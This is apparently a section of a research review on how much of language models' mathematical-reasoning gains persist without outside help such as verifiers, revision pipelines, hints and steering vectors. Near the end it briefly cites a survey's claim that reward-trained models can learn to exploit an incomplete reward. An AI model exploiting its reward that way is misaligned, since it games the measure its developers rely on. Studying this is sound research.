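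### What stayed in the model after Math-Shepherd

The Math-Shepherd experiments date from 2023 and their scores are low by current standards, but they cover enough combinations of training and outside help to test fully how much of the gain remains when the help is removed. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) on labels from sampled continuations. They used it to reward Mistral-7B's steps during training and, at test time, as a verifier to help choose among 256 sampled solutions to each problem.

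Without the outside help at test time, about 55% of the accuracy gain remains on GSM8K and about 30% on MATH. On GSM8K, training raised accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1%, and the help raised it further to 89.1%, so training supplied 6.2 of the 11.2 points. On MATH, training raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.0%, and the help raised it to 43.5%.

The help at test time has two parts. Drawing 256 solutions and taking the most common answer improves accuracy even without a verifier. The full method also weights each vote by the verifier's score.

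| Help at test time | GSM8K, before training | GSM8K, after | MATH, before training | MATH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9% | 84.1% | 28.6% | 33.0% |
| Majority vote | 83.9% | 87.4% | 35.1% | 42.3% |
| Vote weighted by verifier | 86.3% | 89.1% | 38.3% | 43.5% |

For the trained model, the vote alone accounts for 3.3 of the 5.0 points that outside help adds on GSM8K, and 9.3 of the 10.5 points on MATH. The verifier's scores add the remaining 1.7 and 1.2 points. When the verifier chose a solution by itself, the trained model scored 41.1% on MATH, lower than the 42.3% it reached with a plain vote. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the PRM was no longer good enough to judge the improved model.

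Training's 55% share of the gain on GSM8K also depends on the order in which we add the parts. If we add the vote and the verifier first, the model reaches 86.3%, and step-reward training then adds only 2.8 points, or 25% of the total gain. Training and voting seem to fix many of the same mistakes, so whichever we add first is credited with fixing them. Order matters less on MATH, where training's share is 30% if we add it first and 35% if we add it last.

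Some of the remaining gain would have come from outcome-based training anyway. When Wang, Li and colleagues trained the same model with an outcome-trained scorer, it reached 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH. Step scores therefore added 2.3 and 1.7 points, or about 21% and 11% of the total gains.

The MATH shares are approximate, because the scores without help come from the full test set and the scores with help come from a 500-problem subset. More importantly, the training questions were largely variations on problems from GSM8K and MATH. The experiment removed the help without changing the kind of problem, so the remaining gain could reflect a general pattern or greater familiarity with these two datasets.

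Wang, Li and colleagues tried an unfamiliar test, a Hungarian national exam with 33 questions. Solutions chosen by the PRM scored 9 marks higher out of 100 than those chosen by the outcome-trained scorer. But the scorers were choosing among 256 solutions from a different model that had no step-reward training, so the exam tested the verifier rather than what a policy had learned.

### Checking and revising at the Mathematical Olympiad

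Some of the largest gains from outside help come from pipelines that take a model through repeated rounds of checking and revision. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used the following routine:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews and improves its own work.
3. Under a different prompt, the same model acts as a verifier and lists critical errors and gaps in the argument.
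4. The model may then review this list and delete mistaken complaints.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times, and rejects one whose serious errors persist.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with each of three models. Huang and Yang report this as about 85.7%, which corresponds to 36 of the 42 points. For comparison, they cite tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on recent contests. Each model in those tests wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose the best for human grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

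The pipeline doesn't change the model's weights, so none of the gain remains when we remove it. But the pipeline doesn't supply any mathematical knowledge. The same model finds and repairs the errors, so it can evidently do both when prompted.

Part of the outside help is that the model gets more tokens to think with. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per query, and Huang and Yang found that it almost always used them all on its first attempt. Each later step let it use up to 32,768 more. The two conditions didn't use equal amounts of computation, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the checks and how much from the extra thinking.

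A separate team, MathArena, also found a gain when it ran the pipeline on another contest, the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% alone, equivalent to 92nd place among 434 human participants, and 94.5% with the pipeline, equivalent to 3rd place.

### Does the second pass correct the draft or replace it?

A second pass can produce a better answer without using anything in the first draft. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, tested this by having one model revise another's work, answer the question alone, or revise a placeholder with the right format and no real content. These are the results for one pair of models on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions:

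| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini answers | 33.3% |
| Gemini Flash revises GPT-4o-mini's answer | 87.4% |
| Gemini Flash answers alone | 89.9% |
| Gemini Flash revises a placeholder | 90.4% |

The apparent 54-point gain from revision can come entirely from using a stronger model for the second pass, since Gemini Flash did at least as well without the draft.

Programming problems gave a different result. Asking the stronger model to revise an empty program, rather than solve the problem directly, raised accuracy by 25.9 points for one pair of models and 42.9 for the other. Replacing the empty program with the weaker model's real draft lowered accuracy by 3.1 and 7.9 points. When Ning and colleagues swapped the roles, though, the stronger model's drafts helped the weaker one on the programming problems and on most of the question sets.

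None of these tests focused on mathematics. Huang and Yang's pipeline uses the same model throughout, so a stronger reviewer can't explain its gain, but a fresh attempt with more thinking still could. To rule that out, a study would have to compare the pipeline with the same model starting over and using as many tokens.

### Do later models still need such a pipeline?

On problems with a final answer, a strong model that thinks at length may not. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BiVerify*, built a pipeline that first checks an answer against the conditions of the problem and then checks the reasoning in order. It uses algebra software for exact calculations and revises the solution when a check fails. They tested it on 170 contest problems with thinking switched on or off:

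| Model | Thinking | Alone | With pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 44.1% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On, high effort | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Off | 22.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | On, low effort | 50.6% | 66.5% |

Thinking alone raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 44.7 points, more than the pipeline did without thinking. With thinking on, the pipeline added nothing, and all seven other correction methods tested lowered the score. A likely explanation is that the model already checks and revises its work while it thinks, so an external routine mostly repeats this. There were also only about 19 wrong answers left to fix. The pipeline still added 15.9 points for GPT-5.4-mini with low-effort thinking, so a little thinking doesn't replace it.

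Proofs are harder to get right, and outside help still mattered for them in 2026. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a system from three versions of Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra, two of which they had trained further on proofs. The system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than a gold medal required.

In the first round, the three versions wrote 384 proofs for each problem, and two of them judged every proof eight times each. If no proof got full marks from all 16 judgments, the models revised the best ones, for at most eight rounds in total. The system fully solved four problems, three without revision and one after a single round of revision. Even on those three, the models had a lot of help, because the system chose from a large pool of attempts.

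Practice problems give a better idea of what revision adds. Moshkov and colleagues used 30 problems worth 210 points and had a separate panel of models grade the proofs. The top-ranked proofs from the first round scored 158, and the full system, with revision, scored 188. The ranking rules differed slightly, so the 30-point gain is only an approximate measure of revision's effect.

Revising proofs improved the score more than making extra first attempts. Doubling one version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 per problem raised its score only from 135 to 139, while the same version reached 180 with seven more rounds to revise its proofs. Those rounds used much more compute than the doubling, but the small gain from doubling suggests that more first attempts would not have raised the score to 180.

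The judges had to be very strict for this to work, because a wrongly accepted proof can end the search, while a rejected one can still be revised or submitted. In a check of 300 proofs, the 16-judgment rule accepted 1.1% of the incorrect proofs and rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 favourable judgments would have accepted many of the correct proofs that the stricter rule rejected, but also 17% of the incorrect ones.

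All of this concerns one open model. The strongest closed models of late 2026 may need less help with problems at this level.

### Is it the hint or the format?

A hint can change a model's answer even if its content is useless, for example by making the model pay more attention to the question. He, Dai and colleagues, in *Beyond Direct Gains*, therefore compared five conditions on 2,000 undergraduate mathematics problems. For the problem about the train, the hints might look like this (these examples are invented):

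| Condition | Hint |
|---|---|
| No hint | None |
| Format only | "Relevant concept: see the problem below." |
| Helpful | "Relevant concept: distance is speed multiplied by time." |
| Misleading | "Relevant concept: average speeds over equal distances need a harmonic mean." |
| Wrong fact | "Relevant concept: distance is speed divided by time." |

The misleading hint is true but doesn't apply to the problem it accompanies. Each problem also came in three randomized versions so that He and colleagues could see whether a gain held when the details changed.

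Helpful concepts beat the format-only hint in most of the nine settings, but the average gain was only 1.22 points, or about 24 problems in 2,000. The study's abstract describes this as a diagnostic comparison, not a pure measure of what the hint's meaning contributes. A small gain could mean that the models already knew the concepts and applied them unprompted, as we would expect if they had schemas, or that they couldn't use the hints.

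*Scaffolding, Not Stronger Reasoning* tested skill cards, which are short procedures distilled from earlier solutions and added to the prompt when they seem relevant. The cards raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 10.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, 4.2 for GPT-5.4 and 0.6 for GPT-5.5. The gains were smaller for stronger models, which fits the idea that those models already have most of the procedures.

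But the gains disappeared without the exact source cards, presumably the ones made from the test problems. GPT-5.5 then scored 2.6 points lower than with no cards at all. Much of the original benefit may therefore have come from problem-specific guidance rather than procedures that transfer to new problems.

Although GPT-5.5 could do without help, unsuitable help could still mislead it. Random or lower-ranked cards tended to turn its right answers into wrong ones more often than they corrected its wrong ones. Many of the failures came from cards that only partly applied and introduced, for example, the wrong convention or limiting case.

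Errors inside a solution can mislead a model in the same way. In experiments by Amjith and colleagues, the small model with ordinary training solved less than half as many problems when the solution began with a faulty step. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, but such a large drop suggests that the model often continued from the faulty step instead of applying a pattern of its own.

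### Patterns that models have but don't use

Some outside help may work by prompting a model to use a pattern it already has. *Schema for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "schema dormancy" for a model's failure to activate a relevant abstract pattern spontaneously, even though it can use the pattern when a prompt calls for it. Under the definition from the first section, such a pattern is not yet a fully internalised schema, because the model doesn't apply it unprompted.

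The method is based on psychological research into how people use prior knowledge. The model first writes an abstract description of the problem, without solving it. The method then finds a stored schema and worked examples that resemble the description. The model combines these into a schema adapted to the new problem and uses it to answer.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in science, statistics and finance, but not on competition mathematics. The main experiments used examples written by GPT-4o, and every method received the same example:

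| Subject | Example only | Example with written reasoning | Example with schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 45.5% | 46.1% | 51.0% |
| Statistics | 44.4% | 44.7% | 51.1% |
| Finance | 36.7% | 36.0% | 40.3% |

Adding ordinary written reasoning made almost no difference, while forming a schema added about five points on average and helped five of the seven models. This is reasonable evidence that these models could do better with the same information when the prompt made them organize it.

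The result is weaker evidence that the models were using an abstract pattern. The advantage was largest, at 6.5 points, when the example was essentially the same as the question, and it shrank as they became less alike. A good schema should be especially valuable when the example and the question differ on the surface, because copying the example no longer works. When Chen and colleagues gave the models a biology example for chemistry and physics questions, the method produced weaker results. They call this schema disruption, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim in the abstract that the method is robust to examples from the wrong domain.

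The comparison also lacks a format-only control like the one He and colleagues used. A schema prompt makes the model produce extra text before it answers, so some of the gain could come from the additional computation. Replacing the schema with an equally long but irrelevant one would test this.

### A scaffold that exists only in the training data

The word "scaffold" sometimes refers to part of the training data, which isn't present when the model solves a problem. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026) use "cognitive scaffolds" to mean mathematical texts with a visible structure, such as explicit subgoals, separate cases or checks. They replaced part of the mathematics in a model's pretraining data with such texts and kept the total amount of mathematics the same.

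The model's scores on hard problems rose by 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench, but its GSM8K score fell by 6.29%. These appear to be relative changes. If so, a MATH score of 30% would rise to about 37%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that structured reasoning interferes with simple problems that a model could solve directly in ordinary language.

The test prompts didn't contain these scaffolds, so whatever the model gained was in its weights, though it wasn't necessarily a schema. Zhao and colleagues selected the texts by training a simple classifier to distinguish computer code from other writing and then applying it to mathematics. The selected texts averaged 2,821 in length, compared with 531 for the original MATH material, and contained more symbols and far more indentation. The model may have learned general patterns from their structure or benefited from longer and more detailed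 working. We can't determine which from the benchmark scores alone.

### Problems with altered wording or structure

Huang and Yang cite an analysis that found close analogues online for 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME. A model can do well on such problems by adapting a solution it has seen, so deliberately altered problems are a better test than new contest problems.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, generated 100 puzzles about logic circuits and expressed each in 15 ways with exactly the same meaning. In each puzzle, a model must work out how many outputs change when one input flips. A model with a reliable schema for these circuits should score about the same on every version, but performance varied with the wording. Some of the variation may come from difficulty in reading unfamiliar notation,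 which can hinder people too.

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, is a common source of altered math problems. It turns GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and its harder versions also change the problems' structure by adding one or two conditions. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) used this benchmark to test small models trained on automatically modified problems. A 3-billion-parameter model's average score across ordinary and altered tests was 59.35% before this training, 62.00% after GRPO on the original problems, and 64.39% after GRPO on the best modified ones.

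When the method also used MATH problems as starting material, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on GSM8K and on all versions of GSM-Symbolic. But its scores fell on MATH-500 and on GSM-Plus, which alters GSM8K problems in different ways from GSM-Symbolic. A model can therefore learn to handle one kind of change without learning a pattern that works for all of them.

The most useful comparison would test step-trained and answer-trained models on the same altered problems. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such study. Palandye and colleagues trained suitable models, which differed only in the reward, but tested them on ordinary GSM8K problems.

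In one example, the models had to work out how much crepe paper would go around a space measuring 20 by 15 feet. The outcome-trained model multiplied the two lengths and answered 300, the area. The process-trained model added the four sides and correctly answered 70. It may have identified this as a perimeter problem, or it may just have avoided a mistake on this question. Changing the problem to one about area, and then rewording both versions, would help distinguish these possibilities.

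## What does training leave in the weights?

Taking help away from a model shows whether it can work without that help, but not what it has learned. To find that out, researchers compare the trained model with its base model and try to rebuild the difference from simple parts.

### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried this with nine pairs of models. Four of the reasoning models came from reinforcement learning and four from imitating solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had both kinds of training. The method has three stages:

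1. Find the behaviours. The reasoning model solves many problems, and the researchers average its hidden states over each sentence. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that must describe each average using a few features from a short list, then sorts the sentences into 5 to 15 groups. A language model names each group from examples.
2. Learn a vector for each behaviour in the base model. The base model reads the reasoning model's solutions, and the method finds the places where the two models would write different next tokens. The reasoning model's hidden state shows which behaviour each place belongs to. Training adjusts that behaviour's vector until adding it makes the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's token, and a small network learns how strongly to add it.
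3. Combine the two models. The base model writes a new solution while the reasoning model reads along. Where both would write the same token, the method leaves the base model alone. Where they differ, it looks up the behaviour in the reasoning model's hidden state and adds the matching vector to the base model's.

These vectors come from optimization, unlike the steering vectors that researchers make by subtracting one average from another. The hybrid's score then shows how much of the reasoning model's advantage the parts can reproduce:

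share recovered = (hybrid − base) ÷ (reasoning model − base)

Three of the reasoning models started from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The figures show accuracy for the base model, the hybrid and the reasoning model.

| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% → 95.5% → 97.2% | 61.1% → 81.8% → 95.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 69.4% → 78.4% → 97.6% | 61.0% → 66.4% → 97.5% |
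| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7% → 77.9% → 97.9% | 60.9% → 66.3% → 98.3% |

Across three mathematics tests, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning while adding vectors at only 5–12% of tokens. For the gain from imitation, the paper gives 11%, which matches the average only if QwQ-32B is included. The four models trained purely by imitation average about 8%.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills that the base model already has, whereas imitation teaches it new ones. This makes sense because reinforcement learning reinforces solutions the model wrote, while a teacher's solutions may contain techniques the student has never used.

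They also checked that each part of the method mattered. On two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gain. Choosing the behaviour at random cut this to 20–28%, and replacing the learned vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model.

### Does training teach only when to use a skill?

The 76% average combines very different results for small and large models. On the two tests made of MATH problems, the hybrids recovered 83–107% of the gain for the two smallest reinforcement-learning pairs, but only 49–60% for the two largest. Up to half of the larger models' improvement on harder problems therefore remains unexplained.

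The hybrid also relies on external scaffolding, as defined in the first section, because it needs the reasoning model at every token to determine whether the two models disagree and which behaviour should come next. A high score shows that the base model can carry out a behaviour when another system triggers it, but not that it could reason well alone.

A few vectors, applied at a small share of tokens, could in principle convey the answers themselves, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that the vectors are too few and too rarely applied to do so. In a 500-token solution with vectors at 6% of tokens, the method makes 30 choices. With ten vectors to choose from, those choices can carry about 100 bits of information, and a whole number below 1,000 needs only about 10. Nothing suggests that the vectors work as a code for answers, but the small number of interventions doesn't rule out substantial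 help.

The base Qwen2.5-32B model scored slightly lower than the base Qwen2.5-7B model on both GSM8K and MATH-500, although it has more than four times as many parameters. Its low scores probably reflect something besides weak mathematics, such as failing to finish properly or to state an answer clearly. Some of the improvement from the vectors may come from fixing problems like these.

The comparison between the two kinds of training also has limits. All four reinforcement-learning models belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, built on Qwen2.5 and trained on outcome rewards. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for imitation could also mean their method failed to find the right vectors. The experiment also cannot show what step rewards would leave in the weights. A step reward penalizes a badly executed check, so it might improve the model's skill at checking as well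 as its timing. Repeating the experiment on a model trained with PURE or CRM would test this.

### Borrowing tokens instead of behaviours

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the token from a GRPO-trained version of the model wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

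| Condition | Right answers, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, using the base model's own top choice where the two differ | 14.7% |
| Trained model's token wherever the two differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. Over a third of the gain came from a single opening word that the trained model habitually used. In a typical 6,200-token solution, 4% is about 250 tokens, which is more than the phrase "a few decisions" in the paper's subtitle suggests.

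Some of these changes could come from learning when to pause and check. In one solution, the base model added 404 and 405, and the borrowed token "Wait" prompted a check for double counting. But inserting "Wait" by fixed rules did harm. A rule that forced it at section headings after a formula cut accuracy to 4.5%. Another rule inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most likely next tokens. All 282 solutions with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the trained model used the word nearly six times per solution.

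This fits the idea that timing is important, but other findings fit it less well. In a sample of successful solutions, about 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and words such as "Wait" made up under 3%. The base model's confidence was also a good guide to where training had changed its predictions most. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the hard part is choosing the right token at those places. For this pair, training seems to have taught the model what to write next as well as when to intervene. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues suggest keeping only the borrowed tokens that signal reflection and measuring how much of the gain remains.

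How long training lasts may also matter. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), training enabled a small model to solve 29 GSM8K problems it had previously got wrong. The untrained model also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, so training had mainly made existing successes more reliable. But when the researchers restarted a run that seemed to have levelled off and continued it for 2,000 steps, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. In their view, short training brings out existing ability, while longer training adds modest new reasoning.

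The strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can create new procedures comes from an artificial task. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used problems built from a formal grammar, so every operation a model performed was visible. Before reinforcement learning, the model failed the hardest problems in all 1,024 attempts, but afterwards it could solve them within 16. Training first strengthened the basic operations and then combined them into shorter procedures, which is close to what this report calls an internalised schema. The task is far simpler than mathematics in ordinary language, but the result shows that reinforcement learning can do more than improve timing. The dispute over Pass@K is about whether this also happens on real problems.

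### How much can a few trained vectors do?

Another way to find out what reinforcement learning adds is to restrict what it can change. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze all of a model's weights and trained only steering vectors, rewarding correct final answers. Earlier work had found that training one vector per layer could match full training. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, those vectors contain about 100,000 adjustable numbers in total.

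To see what the vectors do, Sinii and colleagues trained one layer's vector at a time and measured average accuracy on six mathematics tests. Most layers gave an improvement, but none matched the full set. What the vectors did depended on the layer:

- In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last layer's vector closed over half of the gap between the base model and full training, mostly by making solutions begin with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, with no vector at all, raised accuracy by 10–11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured opening was "Step", and the effect was smaller.
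- The vector one layer earlier gave a larger gain. It hardly changed which earlier tokens the model drew on, and worked mainly through the part of the final layer that processes each token separately. It favoured words about working, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", perhaps to keep the model from concluding too soon.
- Vectors at earlier layers pushed the final hidden states in broadly similar directions, unlike the last layer's vector. Their effect did not come from reproducing the vectors that training found at later layers.

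The vectors partly carried over to related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B gave the instruction-tuned version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors, but vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version gave the base version only 28%. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse.

These results make the hybrid models' success less surprising. If one fixed vector can produce half of the gain by changing how solutions begin, then much of what outcome training adds, at least in these models, is better use of abilities they already had.

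### Is a permanent vector part of the model?

The first section classified steering vectors as external scaffolding because they are added while the model is in use. That fits the hybrid models, but a constant vector added at every token is harder to classify. Suppose a layer computes f(x) + b, where b is a constant list of numbers called a bias. Adding a vector s gives f(x) + (b + s). An engineer could store b + s as the new bias, and the model would behave exactly as it did with the separate vector.

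A permanent vector of this kind is therefore part of the model. The more useful distinction is whether something outside the model has to choose the vector for each problem or step. The hybrid relies on a second model to do this, while the vectors of Sinii and colleagues need no outside selection, so their gain would remain in a test that removes outside help.

Not everything stored in the weights is a schema. A habit of starting with "To" is stored there and needs no prompt, but it isn't an abstract pattern for solving a kind of problem.

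### Does outside help replace internal work?

If a model relies on a hint, it may do less of the work itself. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, looked for signs of this with a measure they call StALT, which tracks how far hidden states move from one token to the next. It gives more weight to the layers that change the current token's state most:

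StALT = average over tokens of (layer 1's weight × its movement + layer 2's weight × its movement + …)

Suppose a model has two layers, whose states move by 4 and 10 between two tokens. If the layers change the current token's state by 1 and 3, their weights are 0.12 and 0.88, and the token's score is 0.12 × 4 + 0.88 × 10 ≈ 9.3.

In reasoning models, correct solutions to mathematics problems tend to have higher StALT scores than incorrect ones, but the signal is moderate. On MATH-500 with Qwen3-4B, a random correct solution outscored a random incorrect one 69% of the time, while the correct solution was the shorter of the two 71% of the time. StALT still helped to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so it doesn't only measure length.

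Furuya and Tanimura then put parts of DeepSeek-R1's solutions into Qwen3-4B's prompt. As they supplied more, accuracy rose and the model wrote much less. Average StALT fell when the prompt contained half of a solution but returned almost to its starting level when it contained the whole solution. Taken separately, the averages for correct and incorrect solutions both declined. The researchers attribute the recovery in the overall average to the growing share of correct solutions, which score higher. They conclude that the supplied steps replace internal computation.

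The decline in both groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because it can happen even if no score changes:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Average, right | Average, wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without help | 10, right | 8, wrong | 6, wrong | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| With help | 10, right | 8, right | 6, wrong | 9 | 6 | 8 |

Helping the model moves problem 2 from one group to the other, which lowers both averages. The overall average also falls when the model is given half a solution, which does support the researchers' explanation. Comparing problems that the model solves both with and without help would be a better test.

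The measure also fell when Furuya and Tanimura trained Qwen3-4B on the same DeepSeek-R1 solutions and tested it on the same problems, while accuracy rose slightly. They suspect that the model came to rely more on memorized patterns. But a well-learned general pattern might also need less internal work. Telling whether a low score reflects memorization or a general pattern requires a test on new problems.

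### Habits that grow without predicting success

Training can also leave visible habits whose value is uncertain. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label nine behaviours in 15,282 solutions by 15 small open models, some trained to reason at length and some not. For each behaviour, they calculated what they call its lift:

lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

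The reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of solutions, depending on the test, compared with 3–15% for the other models. They also tested hypotheses and expressed uncertainty much more often. Yet on text problems, the lift was only 12 points for self-correction, 1 point for testing hypotheses, and −14 points for expressing uncertainty. The lift was 80 points for calibrated confidence (sounding as certain as the reasoning justifies), but the reasoning models showed this no more often than the others.

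The 80 points are probably inflated. GPT-4o saw the correct answer when it labelled each solution, so it may have been more likely to call a confident solution overconfident if the answer was wrong. Solutions labelled "calibrated" were right 99.6% of the time, so the label may mostly reflect whether the answer was correct.

The low figure for self-correction is also misleading, because models correct themselves more on hard problems. Nyandwi and colleagues controlled for this by having Qwen3-4B solve each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times. Among the reasoning version's attempts at the same problem, accuracy was 27 points higher when the model corrected itself, close to the 31-point difference for calibrated confidence. Accuracy was almost the same whether or not the model expressed uncertainty. Training therefore seems to amplify one habit that goes with success and others that make little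 difference. The 27-point difference is a correlation, so it doesn't show that making a model correct itself more would help, and the "Wait" experiments suggest that it might not.

Some of these habits appear before reinforcement learning begins. Nyandwi and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3-7B that had learned only by imitation. The version trained on long reasoning corrected itself in 34.5% of solutions, while the ordinary version did so in 1.0%. This fits the idea that imitation can teach a model new behaviours, although it doesn't show that the model performs them well.

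### How much checking has moved inside?

In the September 2026 survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Cai, Wang and colleagues distinguish proposing the next step from controlling the whole solution, which includes checking steps, going back and deciding when to stop. They argue that imitation strengthens local control but leaves overall checking and correction "only weakly internalized". They think training on rewards also teaches only partial control, because a model can learn to exploit an incomplete reward.

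Much of the survey's direct evidence about self-correction comes from older models. In one experiment, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0% when it reviewed its own answers, and rose to 97.5% with outside feedback. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that models such as DeepSeek-R1 have since learned to do some checking and revision through reinforcement learning.

Newer results suggest that this progress is real. Nyandwi and colleagues found that in MATH-500 solutions with at least one detected flaw, reasoning models still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for other models. They call this recovery, but the figure also includes false positives, where the model never repaired the flaw. Across flawed solutions, accuracy was 39 points higher when the model had corrected itself, which suggests that many of the recoveries were repairs. The BiVerify results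 also support this progress, since an outside checking routine did not improve DeepSeek-V4-Flash once the model could think at length.

The survey's description therefore seems too pessimistic for contest problems with a final answer. It fits proofs better, where the Nemotron system still gained a lot from outside judges and repeated revision. It may also fit unfamiliar kinds of problem, where Cai and colleagues warn that internal checking could stop working without any visible sign. LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments used by Nyandwi and colleagues, gives some reason for concern. Reasoning models reached the right answer in only 11.1% of flawed solutions, compared with 24.5% for the other models, and their overall accuracy was also lower. Part of that difference arose because the other models more often took shortcuts, which counted as flaws but happened to work.
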